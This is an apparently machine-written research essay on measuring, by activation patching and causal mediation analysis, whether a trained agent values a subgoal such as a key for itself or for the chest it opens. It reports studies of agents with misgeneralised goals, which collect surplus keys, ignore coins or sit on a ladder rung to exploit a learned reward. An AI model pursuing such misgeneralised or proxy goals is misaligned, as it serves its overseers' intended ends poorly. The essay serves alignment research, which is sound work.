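# Measuring by causal mediation analysis how far a network values a subgoal for the sake of its end

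## What it means for a network to value a subgoal for itself or for its end

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing a cause's effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Medical researchers use it to study, for example, how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lower blood pressure. Researchers can make the same division inside an artificial neural network, where they can inspect and change every intermediate quantity. Here, the network has learned to pick up keys in a world where keys open chests, and the aim is to measure how much of the value it places on a key depends on the chest.

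In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The agent is usually a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each observation. Many such networks have two outputs. The policy, or actor, assigns a probability to each available action. The critic outputs a single number that estimates the total reward still to come from the present situation, usually counting distant reward slightly less than near reward.

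The other pair of terms, terminal and instrumental value, comes from philosophy and decision theory. A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it because it leads to something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes instrumental value as derived from what the thing achieves. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example that people make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it. It notes that in a well-functioning mind an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. In the running example, the key is the subgoal and opening the chest is the end. An agent that values keys only instrumentally should lose interest in them once there is nothing left to unlock.

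The same thing can be valued both for itself and for its end. For example, people jog because they like it and because it is good for their health. We therefore measure the degree of terminality, which is the share of the subgoal's value that does not depend on the end as the network represents it.

### Why nobody can simply look it up

The network is trained with a reward function, but the finished network runs without it and contains no copy of it. The nearest thing to a utility function in the network is the critic, which estimates the sum of future reward. A key raises that sum whether it gives reward itself or leads to a chest that does, so the critic's estimate alone doesn't show whether the network values the key for itself or for the chest.

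A toy case shows the difficulty precisely. Let K be 1 when the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. Let E be an activation that is 1 when the network represents the chest as attainable and 0 otherwise. In training, a key always makes the chest attainable, so E and K always agree. We then consider three critics, each a one-line formula.

| Critic | Output | No key | Key | Key, with E forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
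| A | 10E | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10K | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6E + 4K | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The three critics give identical outputs in every situation that occurs in training, and an agent that follows any of them will behave identically. Critic A values the key only for the sake of the chest, while the value critic B gives the key does not depend on the chest at all. For critic C, 4 out of 10 points of the key's value remain when the chest is removed, so its degree of terminality is 0.4. Only the last column distinguishes the three, and filling it in requires changing E inside the network while leaving K unchanged. Interpretability researchers do this by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run.

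One could also just read the coefficients of a one-line formula, but real networks have thousands to billions of weights, which are far harder to read. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the weights of large language models unfathomable to the engineer. They note that researchers customarily train probes instead, small models that try to decode information from a network's internal states. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reported a partial success at reading weights directly. The experimenters gave Anthropic's model Claude the weights of small networks trained on Atari games and asked which game each had learned, without listing candidates. Claude named Pong and Freeway in five attempts out of five and Breakout in four out of five, but failed on the fourth game. Breakout was also its most common answer overall, which slightly weakens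 that result. Identifying the game is impressive, but someone who learned from the weights that a network had trained on keys and chests would still not know which of the three critics it resembled.

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a much broader conclusion, that goal-directedness has no objective measure, partly because one can always describe a goal more finely or more coarsely. Measuring a key's value supports a narrower claim, relative to one end the researcher names and one number the researcher chooses to read.

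Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, inferred agents' values from their choices. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects that it had never had to choose between. They gave every object a score for each agent, such that the probability of choosing A over B is σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences. Agents also kept some preference for features they had learned to pursue in the first stage of training, even after a second stage that no longer rewarded them.

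A score of this kind ranks objects without recording why each ranks where it does. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar criticism of attempts to learn human values by fitting a reward function to behaviour. If Miriam gets vaccinated, such a function can record that she values being vaccinated, but not that she expects the vaccine to keep her free of flu, so it gives no grounds for inferring that she values staying free of flu. Critics A, B and C would likewise all get the same score for the key.

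### Agents that collect keys they do not need

The running example comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their Keys and Chests environment, the agent sees a maze as an image. When it walks over a key, the key goes into an inventory. When it reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens, which uses up one key. The agent gets reward only for opening chests.

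During training the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used. At test time Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, which made half of the keys surplus. The rules and the reward stayed the same. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the detour only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display, in the corner of the screen, while a chest remained unopened.

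Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to gather as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They offer this description as a hypothesis that fits the behaviour, and other objectives might fit it too. They give no percentages for surplus keys, so the finding is qualitative.

Training could easily produce such an agent. If keys are scarce, taking every key works well, and no training maze penalises it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the environment with a larger imbalance between keys and chests (3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training mazes, 10 keys and 3 chests at test) and varied how many mazes of the test kind they mixed into training. Under the standard method, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept over-collecting keys until roughly 10%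 of the training mazes had surplus keys. The same reward function thus produces different agents depending on the training mazes, which is one more reason not to infer an agent's values from its reward.

Language models show something similar without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In other grids,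 two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

How much weight can these figures bear? Less than one might think, because none of them comes with the control rate that it needs:

- The 17% has no matching grid without a key. The model collects a key just by stepping on its square, so some of these pickups may be accidents of the route.
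- The 75% has no matching grid either, and it rests on few moves, since the model's accuracy in this condition was 97.2%. On an open grid two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to any square outside its own row and column. Random errors would therefore often point at the key.
- For the 67.3% Arghal and colleagues did run matched grids without the key, but they do not report how often the model took the same path there. An even split is the natural guess for an indifferent agent. A model with a habit of, say, going right before going down might depart from it with no key in sight.

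On the matched grids, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a small difference in the direction one would expect if the key got in the way. Overall, the results make it likely that a useless key attracts this model somewhat, but they do not establish how strongly.

### Four explanations of a surplus key

Even if the attraction is real in both kinds of agent, it would be premature to say that the agent values keys for themselves. That is only one possible explanation. If it is correct, the network resembles critic B or C, in that the key adds to the number that guides action even when the network represents no chest to open.

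Habit would produce the same walk through the maze. An agent that has approached keys many thousands of times with good results may have a policy in which seeing a key triggers the approach directly, without any estimate of the key's value.

Or the network may have a false belief. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, another key practically always meant another chest. If the network still represents a further chest as attainable when none is left, its valuation of the key is purely instrumental and rests on a mistake. GPT-OSS-20B had even more reason to make such a mistake, because the prompt that Arghal and colleagues used still explained, in the grids without a door, that keys unlock doors and that one must pick up the key before opening a door. Arghal and colleagues instead conjecture that the cause is associations from the model's training data, where keys commonly go with progress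 in games. Those associations could amount to a belief that keys are useful or just to an attraction to the word.

A bare pull is a distraction that draws the network's moves off course without the network valuing the object, as a flashing sign draws the eye. The agent that chased the key pictures in its own inventory display seems to be an example, though it may simply have failed to tell a picture of a held key from a key in the maze.

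In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Under this definition, means as well as ends can be intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive.

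To find out whether the agent wants the key only as a means, one should therefore guarantee that the chest will open whatever the agent does, without guaranteeing the key. Walking past the key is then just as good as taking it for an agent with critic A, but it forfeits 4 points for an agent with critic C. Ward and colleagues allow for such mixed motives with the example of a donor who wants to help people, look good and get a tax deduction, but who would not donate for any one of these reasons alone.

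Applying this to a maze agent raises two difficulties. The first is that Ward and colleagues relate intention to the agent's own model of the world, so a guarantee has no effect unless it enters that model. An experimenter can remove every chest from the maze or leave them all open, but if the network still represents a chest as locked, the surplus keys it collects do not show whether it values keys terminally. This is the main reason for intervening on the internal representation of the end instead of on the maze. The second difficulty is that habit would lead the agent to the key under any guarantee. Intervening on the represented end does not by itself distinguish habit from terminal value, so any value that remains afterwards needs further interpretation.

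### How much a small terminal share can matter

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the damage from valuing a means slightly too much can be large. In other cases it is small, as when an agent that values keys slightly too much wastes a few steps but still opens the chests.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move on takes the agent to the instrumental state with a small probability ε. There the reward is −1, and the agent can either stay or move on to the terminal state. The terminal state gives a large reward M and returns the agent directly to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on, and averages a reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, receiving −1 per step forever.

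Now let the agent optimise a slightly wrong reward function r̂ in place of the true one, r. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates means and ends to degree β if, up to a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where V is the value of a state, roughly the future reward that it leads to under the best policy relative to the long-run average. With β = 0 the function is correct. With β = 1 it treats being on the way to reward as though it were reward. Their theorem states that for any fixed β above zero, however small, there are M large enough and ε small enough that the policy which is best by r̂ is the worst possible by r.

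With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. The instrumental state's value is about 97 points higher than the common state's, because the big reward is one move away. Mixing in 3% of V raises the instrumental state's reward from −1 to about 1.9. Under this wrong reward function, an agent that stays there collects about 1.9 per step, while one that keeps moving on collects about 1.0, since it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. It starts staying when β is just above 2%.

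An agent can stop at a subgoal instead of pursuing its end when it cannot reach the end often and can stay at the stage before it for any length of time. Marklund and colleagues describe a case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to traverse a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned function already rewarded being close to success.

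All of this concerns reward functions that people write down or fit to human choices. Marklund and colleagues did not look at values inside a trained network, and a network need not maximise anything consistently. But the same arithmetic applies to the extent that an agent acts to maximise an internal valuation that gives the key a little weight of its own. Environments where keys are plentiful and chests are rare are the kind to worry about. A useful measurement should give a number and an estimate of its error, because a result of "mostly instrumental" is not very reassuring if 2% can be enough.

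### What researchers have done so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the whole measurement on a trained agent, from finding the represented end to reporting what share of a subgoal's value is lost when the end is removed. Mediation analysis has been used in reinforcement learning for a different purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, Herlau and Larsen (2020) used a target inspired by it to help an agent discover which features of its environment are causes that it can manipulate and that predict the outcome.

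The closest work on a key-collecting agent is *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The agent learned Heist, a maze game in which up to three keys (blue, then green, then red) open the locks between it and a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, and with the gem and the three keys in separate arms, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time, though it didn't need a key to reach the gem. Adding one constant to all the activations in a single layer made it go to the green key instead, in 94% of trials at the best setting. Setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze made it avoid those regions every time.

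These interventions show that a researcher can change which object such an agent pursues by changing its activations, while the agent still navigates competently. They do not separate the part of the blue key's value that depends on the gem from the part that does not. To do that, a researcher would have to find the activations that represent the gem's value, set them to what they would be if no gem were available, and measure how much of the key's value remained. The method combines these steps, each of which has precedents in work on other networks and other questions.

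## Define the direct and indirect effects to be measured

To split the key's value, we compare runs of the network in which the key and the represented end change separately. The represented end is the set of activations that encode either the value the network assigns to the chest or its estimate of the chance that the chest will open. There are several ways to make the comparison, and they give completely different answers for some networks. Statisticians developed these methods for studying people before anyone applied them to networks, so a medical example is the easiest place to start.

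### Direct and indirect effects in people

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes a trial that randomly assigns smokers either to quit or to keep smoking. The researchers record who has high blood pressure after one month and who has had a heart attack after three. Smoking may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure and in other ways, and the question is how much of the harm comes from those other ways.

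Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the pure direct effect for questions like this in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. For one person, it is the difference between his outcome if he smokes but his blood pressure is what it would have been had he quit, and his outcome if he quits.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, adopted the same definition under the name "natural direct effect". Pearl illustrates it with a US court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes the employee's qualifications, which stay at their actual level.

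The indirect effect is harder to isolate. Holding blood pressure constant blocks the route through blood pressure, but we can't block the direct route by holding anything constant. Pearl's solution is to leave the cause alone and change only the mediator, the variable in the middle. If we give a person who has quit smoking the blood pressure he would have had as a smoker, any change in his risk must come from blood pressure.

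The controlled direct effect compares smoking with quitting while the mediator is fixed at one chosen value for everybody. It can be zero when the pure (or natural) direct effect is not, and vice versa. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works for him only if he takes aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because it is measured at the amount of aspirin he would take without the drug, which is none. If we instead fix his aspirin intake at a normal dose, the drug has an effect. Both results are correct, because they are for different levels of aspirin.

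### The run that no trial can observe

Measuring the pure direct effect requires the outcome for a person who smokes but has the blood pressure he would have had as a non-smoker. Robins and Richardson point out that to observe this outcome, one would have to make him quit, measure his blood pressure, return him to his pre-trial state, and then make him smoke while forcing his blood pressure to the measured value. Returning him to that state is usually impossible, especially when the outcome is death. Random assignment does not help, because it compares two groups of people rather than one person under two conditions.

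Medical and social researchers therefore rely on assumptions to estimate these effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) lists them. Two of them are that the treatment, the mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes, and that nothing influenced by the treatment in turn influences both the mediator and the outcome. A further assumption links a person's outcome under one treatment to their mediator under the other, and no experiment on smoking and blood pressure alone could refute it. Robins and Richardson report that some critics consider the quantity unscientific for this reason.

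In a neural network the problem disappears, because one can run the same network twice:

1. Run the network on a situation without the key, and store the value of the represented end.
2. Run it on the same situation with the key. When the computation reaches the represented end, overwrite it with the stored value.
3. Let the remaining steps go ahead as usual, and record the readout, which is the number taken as the network's valuation (for example, the critic's output).

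The weights are fixed, so the first run does not affect the second. Some agents carry a memory between time steps, but the researcher can restore it exactly before each run. The researcher can then directly measure the mixed run, in which the key is present but the end is represented as if the key were absent. This requires no assumptions about common causes, because the researcher is not inferring anything from a population.

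In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this possibility to study gender bias in language models, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a 3.1% probability of coming next and "she" 22.4%. They measured the ratio of the first probability to the second, about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

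The mediators were neurons or attention heads (the components that move information between words). For the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the chosen mediator at its value from the "nurse" prompt. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in place and gave the mediator its value from the "man" prompt. Both operations are activation patching. Dividing by the starting ratio scales every effect for a single prompt equally, so the shares stay the same. It does affect averages over prompts, because prompts with a small starting ratio count for more.

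Some of their results are directly relevant to measuring a key's value. In a second set of prompts, which tested whom a pronoun refers to, the direct and indirect effects of the attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, which was not guaranteed in a network with so many nonlinear steps. In the small GPT-2, swapping ten of the 144 heads was enough to reproduce the effect of swapping all of them.

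Neurons behaved differently. When Vig and colleagues swapped the small model's neurons one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, but swapping all of them together gave 112.3, the entire total effect. The joint effect must equal the total effect, because swapping every neuron at the word "nurse" amounts to feeding in the word "man". Similarly, a researcher who overwrites everything in the network that responds to the key will find that all of the key's value is indirect, while one who overwrites a single neuron may find that almost none of it is. The split between direct and indirect effects depends on which activations are overwritten, and it is informative about the chest only if those activations represent the chest and not the key.

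### The effects for a key and a chest

Let k be 1 if a key is reachable and 0 if it is not. Let m be the represented end. Write m₀ for the value that m takes by itself in the run without the key, and m₁ for its value in the run with the key. V(k, m) is the readout. The effects are then differences between pairs of runs:

| Effect | Difference between readouts |
|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | V(1, m₁) − V(0, m₀) |
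| Pure direct effect (PDE) | V(1, m₀) − V(0, m₀) |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | V(0, m₁) − V(0, m₀) |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) at a chosen value c | V(1, c) − V(0, c) |

The PDE and the PIE need not add up to the total effect (TE). The difference is the interaction (INT), which appears only when both the key and the represented end change, so TE = PDE + PIE + INT.

Now take a toy network whose readout is

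V = 2k + 10m.

Here m represents how likely the chest is to be opened. It is 0.1 without the key, since another key might still turn up, and 0.9 with it. There are four runs:

| Run | k | m | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Key, with m as if there were none | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| No key, with m as if there were one | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

The total effect is 11 − 1 = 10. The PDE is 3 − 1 = 2 and the PIE is 9 − 1 = 8. These add up to the total effect, so the interaction is zero. The direct share, which is the PDE divided by the total effect, is 20%. In this network the controlled direct effect is also 2 for any value of m, because the term 10m cancels between the two runs. The researcher can calculate the direct share from the readouts alone, without reading the formula.

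### One name for two quantities

In the literature, "natural indirect effect" refers to two quantities that are equal in the additive network but not in general. Pearl, like Vig and colleagues, uses it for what is here called the PIE, which is measured by starting from the run without the key and raising only the represented end. Zhou and Wodtke use it for V(1, m₁) − V(1, m₀), which is measured by starting from the run with the key and lowering only the represented end. Epidemiologists also often use this second meaning, as in *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*. The second quantity is PIE + INT in the notation above, and some authors call it the total indirect effect.

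Zhou and Wodtke's definition has the advantage that the indirect effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect. It is also closely related to Pearl's definition. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect of adding the cause minus the indirect effect of removing it. For the key, the indirect effect of removal is V(1, m₀) − V(1, m₁), which is Zhou and Wodtke's indirect effect with the sign reversed.

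Still, the difference can be as large as the total effect. Suppose that V = 10 × k × m, and that m is 0 without the key and 1 with it. Raising m in the run without the key leaves the readout at 0, so Pearl's indirect effect is 0. Lowering m in the run with the key takes the readout from 10 to 0, so Zhou and Wodtke's is 10. Two papers could therefore describe the same network in the same terms, with one reporting that none of the key's value passes through the chest and the other that all of it does.

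Interpretability researchers often use "indirect effect" more loosely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the change in the readout when one sets a mediator to some other value while the input stays the same. This definition leaves open which input one starts from and where the other value comes from. If the input contains no key and the new value comes from a run with a key, the result is the PIE, apart from its sign. If the input contains a key and the new value comes from a run without one, the result is PIE + INT. If the new value is zero or an average over many inputs, the result may be neither. The only safe practice is to state which run's readout one subtracted from which.

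### When the end gates the key's value

So far the represented end has been a probability, and the key raises it. But the chest also has to be worth something to the network. Consider a second toy network,

V = k(2 + 8g),

where g is the worth of opening the chest, as the network represents it. In ordinary runs g is 1 with or without the key, because finding a key does not make the contents of a chest any more valuable. Without the key the readout is 0, and with the key it is 10, so the total effect is again 10.

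To measure the pure direct effect (PDE), we run the network with the key and set g to its value from the run without the key. Because g is 1 in both runs, the readout stays at 10, so the PDE is 10 and the direct share is 100%. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is 0, also because g is the same in both runs.

This network values keys mostly for the sake of the chest. If we set g to 0 in both runs, so that the network represents the chest as worthless, the readout is 2 with the key and 0 without it. The controlled direct effect at g = 0 is therefore 2, compared with a total effect of 10. We call this direct effect divided by the total effect the residual share, which here is 20%.

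The direct share was also calculated correctly. None of the key's effect passes through g, because g does not respond to the key. In statistics, g is a moderator, a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect without transmitting any of it. In Pearl's aspirin example, the drug's direct effect on the patient likewise depends on the level at which one holds the aspirin.

The gap between the two shares comes from the "reference interaction" in VanderWeele's four-part decomposition of effects, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives in full. The reference interaction is the change in the key's effect as the mediator goes from a chosen level to the level it has without the key. The pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect at the chosen level plus this interaction. In the gating network, the interaction is 10 − 2 = 8. It is zero in the additive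 network and in any network that already represents the end as absent when there is no key, so the direct and residual shares are equal in those networks.

### Attainment and worth in one network

The two toy networks might seem like different kinds of agent, but an ordinary estimate of expected value contains both. Let the readout be

V = 2k + pw,

where p is the represented probability of opening the chest and w is its represented worth. Let p be 0.1 without the key and 0.9 with it, and let w be 10 in both cases. The readouts are 1 and 11, exactly as in the additive network. Suppose that one researcher finds the activation for p and another finds the activation for w:

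| Activation changed | PDE | Direct share | CDE with it set to 0 | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, the probability | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| w, the worth | 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

They study the same network and key, but their direct shares are 20% and 100%. Their residual shares agree because setting either factor of a product to zero makes the product zero.

In general, expected attainment can mediate the key's value, while worth mostly moderates it. The distinction is not strict, because a trained network may not represent the two separately. For example, a single activation might rise both when the chest becomes more likely to open and when the chest gets closer and its reward therefore counts for more.

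The direct share measures how much of the difference a key makes to the valuation would remain if the key did not change the represented end. It describes the route by which the key affects the valuation, and is worth measuring only for an activation that the key changes. The residual share measures how much of that difference would remain if the network represented no end worth pursuing, which is much closer to the degree of terminality defined at the outset and to what people mean when they ask whether an agent wants keys for their own sake.

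The direct share has the practical advantage that the experimenter doesn't have to choose m₀, because the network computes it in the run without the key. For the residual share, the experimenter has to decide which activations count as "no end", and in a real network this is rarely as simple as setting activations to zero.

### Two definitions stated over the environment

Researchers had already defined related concepts without looking inside the agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what influences what, with special nodes for the agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximise. In one example, an algorithm chooses posts to show to a user and is rewarded for how often the user clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions influence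 the number of clicks.

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, giving X the value it would have had under some other decision, while keeping everything else the same, changes the expected utility. An algorithm rewarded for clicks has such an incentive on the user's opinions, since changing them changes the clicks. They note that this is Pearl's natural indirect effect, running from the decision through X to the utility. They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Designers can therefore remove the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, which removes the path through the user's opinions.

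An agent's decision whether to fetch a key influences whether it has one, which influences whether a chest opens, which determines the reward. This path from the decision through the key to the reward makes an incentive to control the key possible. But there would also be a path if the reward function gave 4 points for the key itself. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the key matters for utility, but not whether it matters as a means or for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues also say that their results do not help to compare the strength of incentives, so the results cannot be used to calculate what share of the key's value comes from its use as a means.

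The definition is also about optimal policies for a given utility. Once an agent in the Keys and Chests mazes has enough keys for all the chests, another key adds nothing to its reward, so it has no incentive to get one. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained went after surplus keys anyway, which no definition based on optimal policies can explain.

The intention test of Ward and colleagues comes closer, because it concerns an agent's reasons for what it actually does. As before, the test guarantees an outcome under another action and checks whether that action becomes just as good. Formally, if an agent follows policy π, we compute the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂ while fixing a set of outcomes at the values π would have brought about. The agent intended those outcomes if π̂ now does at least as well as π and no smaller set of outcomes would have been enough. This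 last condition excludes side effects. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He did not intend to destroy the car, because fixing the insurance payment alone makes leaving the garage standing just as good for him.

In the additive network, the run with k = 0 and m = 0.9 corresponds to guaranteeing the chest while the agent walks past the key. Its readout is 9, against 11 for fetching the key, so the chest cannot be the agent's whole reason for fetching the key. Ward and colleagues' test ends with that conclusion, but the shortfall of 2 is also a controlled direct effect, with the end fixed as attained instead of absent. The two versions agree here but can differ when the key and the end interact, as they do when V = 10km.

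Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utility. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter fixes that outcome. They apply this to agents trained on the video game CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level carried on to the end even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

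The behavioural version is easy to apply, but it can badly mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. They meant the added sentence to fix only the user's knowledge, but it probably also alerted the model to what it was translating. That explanation is far more plausible than the naive reading, which infers that the model had intended to teach the user because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was fixed.

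### What moving inside the network adds and loses

Intervening on activations is an attempt to change only the intended variable. It takes effect even if the agent would have misread a change to the maze. The agent does not need to be optimal, or even particularly competent. The result is a number, so one can distinguish a residual share of 2% from one of 40%.

Applying the analysis to a trained network also has disadvantages. The designer of an environment usually knows its causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem then holds for every optimal policy. A researcher studying a trained network has no diagram with the represented end marked on it, and the findings have been shown only for the runs tested. The outcome also changes from utility, which is by definition what the agent is supposed to care about, to V, a number in the network that the researcher has chosen to treat as a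 valuation. If the policy ignores the critic's output, a change in that output is weak evidence about values.

The problem with the translation request can also recur in a new form. Zhou and Wodtke's assumptions for human studies include that the mediator has no hidden versions with different effects on the outcome. Similarly, a network's overwritten activations may carry something besides the end, such as the distance to the key, so that the patch changes two things.

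Their list also requires every combination of treatment and mediator to have some chance of occurring. A researcher can force any combination on a network, including ones that never occurred in training, and the network will still return a number. In the keys example, a visible key with a chest represented as out of reach may be such a combination. A readout of 3 in that run could reflect how the network values keys, or only how it extrapolates to activations it did not process in training.

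## Choose the valuation to read out and the situations to compare

A trained network does not directly output the value it places on a key, so the researcher has to choose a readout, a number to stand for that value. The effects are all differences between readouts, and the same network can appear to value the key mostly instrumentally on one readout and mostly terminally on another. The results also depend on how the situation with the key differs from the situation without it.

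### The critic and the action scores

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the critic's output is the obvious valuation to read out, but using it assumes that the critic's estimate of future reward also drives the agent's actions. This is partly true during training, because the algorithm makes an action more likely when its results beat that estimate. But the trained agent usually chooses its actions using the policy alone, in which case deleting the critic would not change them.

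The alternative is to read the policy. Before it outputs probabilities, the policy computes a score for each action, called a logit. The readout is the score of the step towards the key minus the score of a step that ignores it, which equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Under ideal conditions this difference measures value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give the relevant equation, which holds for an optimal agent that is also rewarded for keeping its choices varied:

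log π(a) = (Q(a) − v)/τ

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is that action's value, v is the value of the situation as a whole, and τ is an unknown constant. Subtracting the equation for action b from the equation for action a cancels v and leaves (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ. Dividing the direct effect by the total effect then cancels τ.

Real agents satisfy the equation only roughly. Habit can also raise the score for a step towards a key, so the action scores measure whatever influences the agent's behaviour, which may or may not be a valuation in the stricter sense.

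### One network, two answers

Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose actor and critic disagree. In their CoinRun training levels, the coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay next to the wall at the right end. After training, they compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. By this readout, the agent values being at the end wall.

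They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on that output would stay there, or come back after passing through. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept moving right, so judging by its actions, it values moving right.

Neither part of the network was trained on the space beyond the wall, because the episode ended at the coin. That makes the disagreement less surprising, but patched runs can be just as different from what a network was trained on.

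The measured direct share can depend heavily on which valuation is read out. Suppose an agent's critic computes 2k + 10m, as in the additive network, while its action-score difference is 1.2k + m. As before, m is 0.1 without the key and 0.9 with it. The critic's direct share is 20%. The action-score difference rises from 0.1 to 2.1, and 1.2 of that rise is direct, so its direct share is 60%.

It also matters whether the agent's actor and critic share a network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share most of their layers with agents that have a separate network for each. In games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun, the separate networks held different information. For example, a measure of how well consecutive moments can be told from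 unrelated ones was 324% higher in the critic's network than in a shared network, and 96% lower in the actor's. In an agent with separate networks, patching the critic can't affect the actions, and a representation of the chest found in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

If the question is what the agent will do, the action scores should be the main readout, with the critic's result reported alongside them. An average of the two would not accurately describe either part of the network.

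### Agents without a critic or usable action scores

Action scores are of little use once a language model has reasoned its way to a decision. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen action is then close to 1, however uncertain the model was before. They instead estimated its uncertainty by counting how often it chose each move over ten runs per grid. Counting is robust but coarse, since ten runs are too few to distinguish a probability of 95% from one of 99%.

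Research on the preferences of language models also relies mostly on choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a utility function to a model's stated choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required its 20 models to perform the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restricts each choice to a single output token. However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two options does not separate strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty. When models were free to stay neutral in concrete scenarios, many consistently answered that it depends or that they had no preference. Likewise, an agent that takes the key in 60% of runs might be mildly attracted to it, or it might be nearly indifferent and have a habit of turning left.

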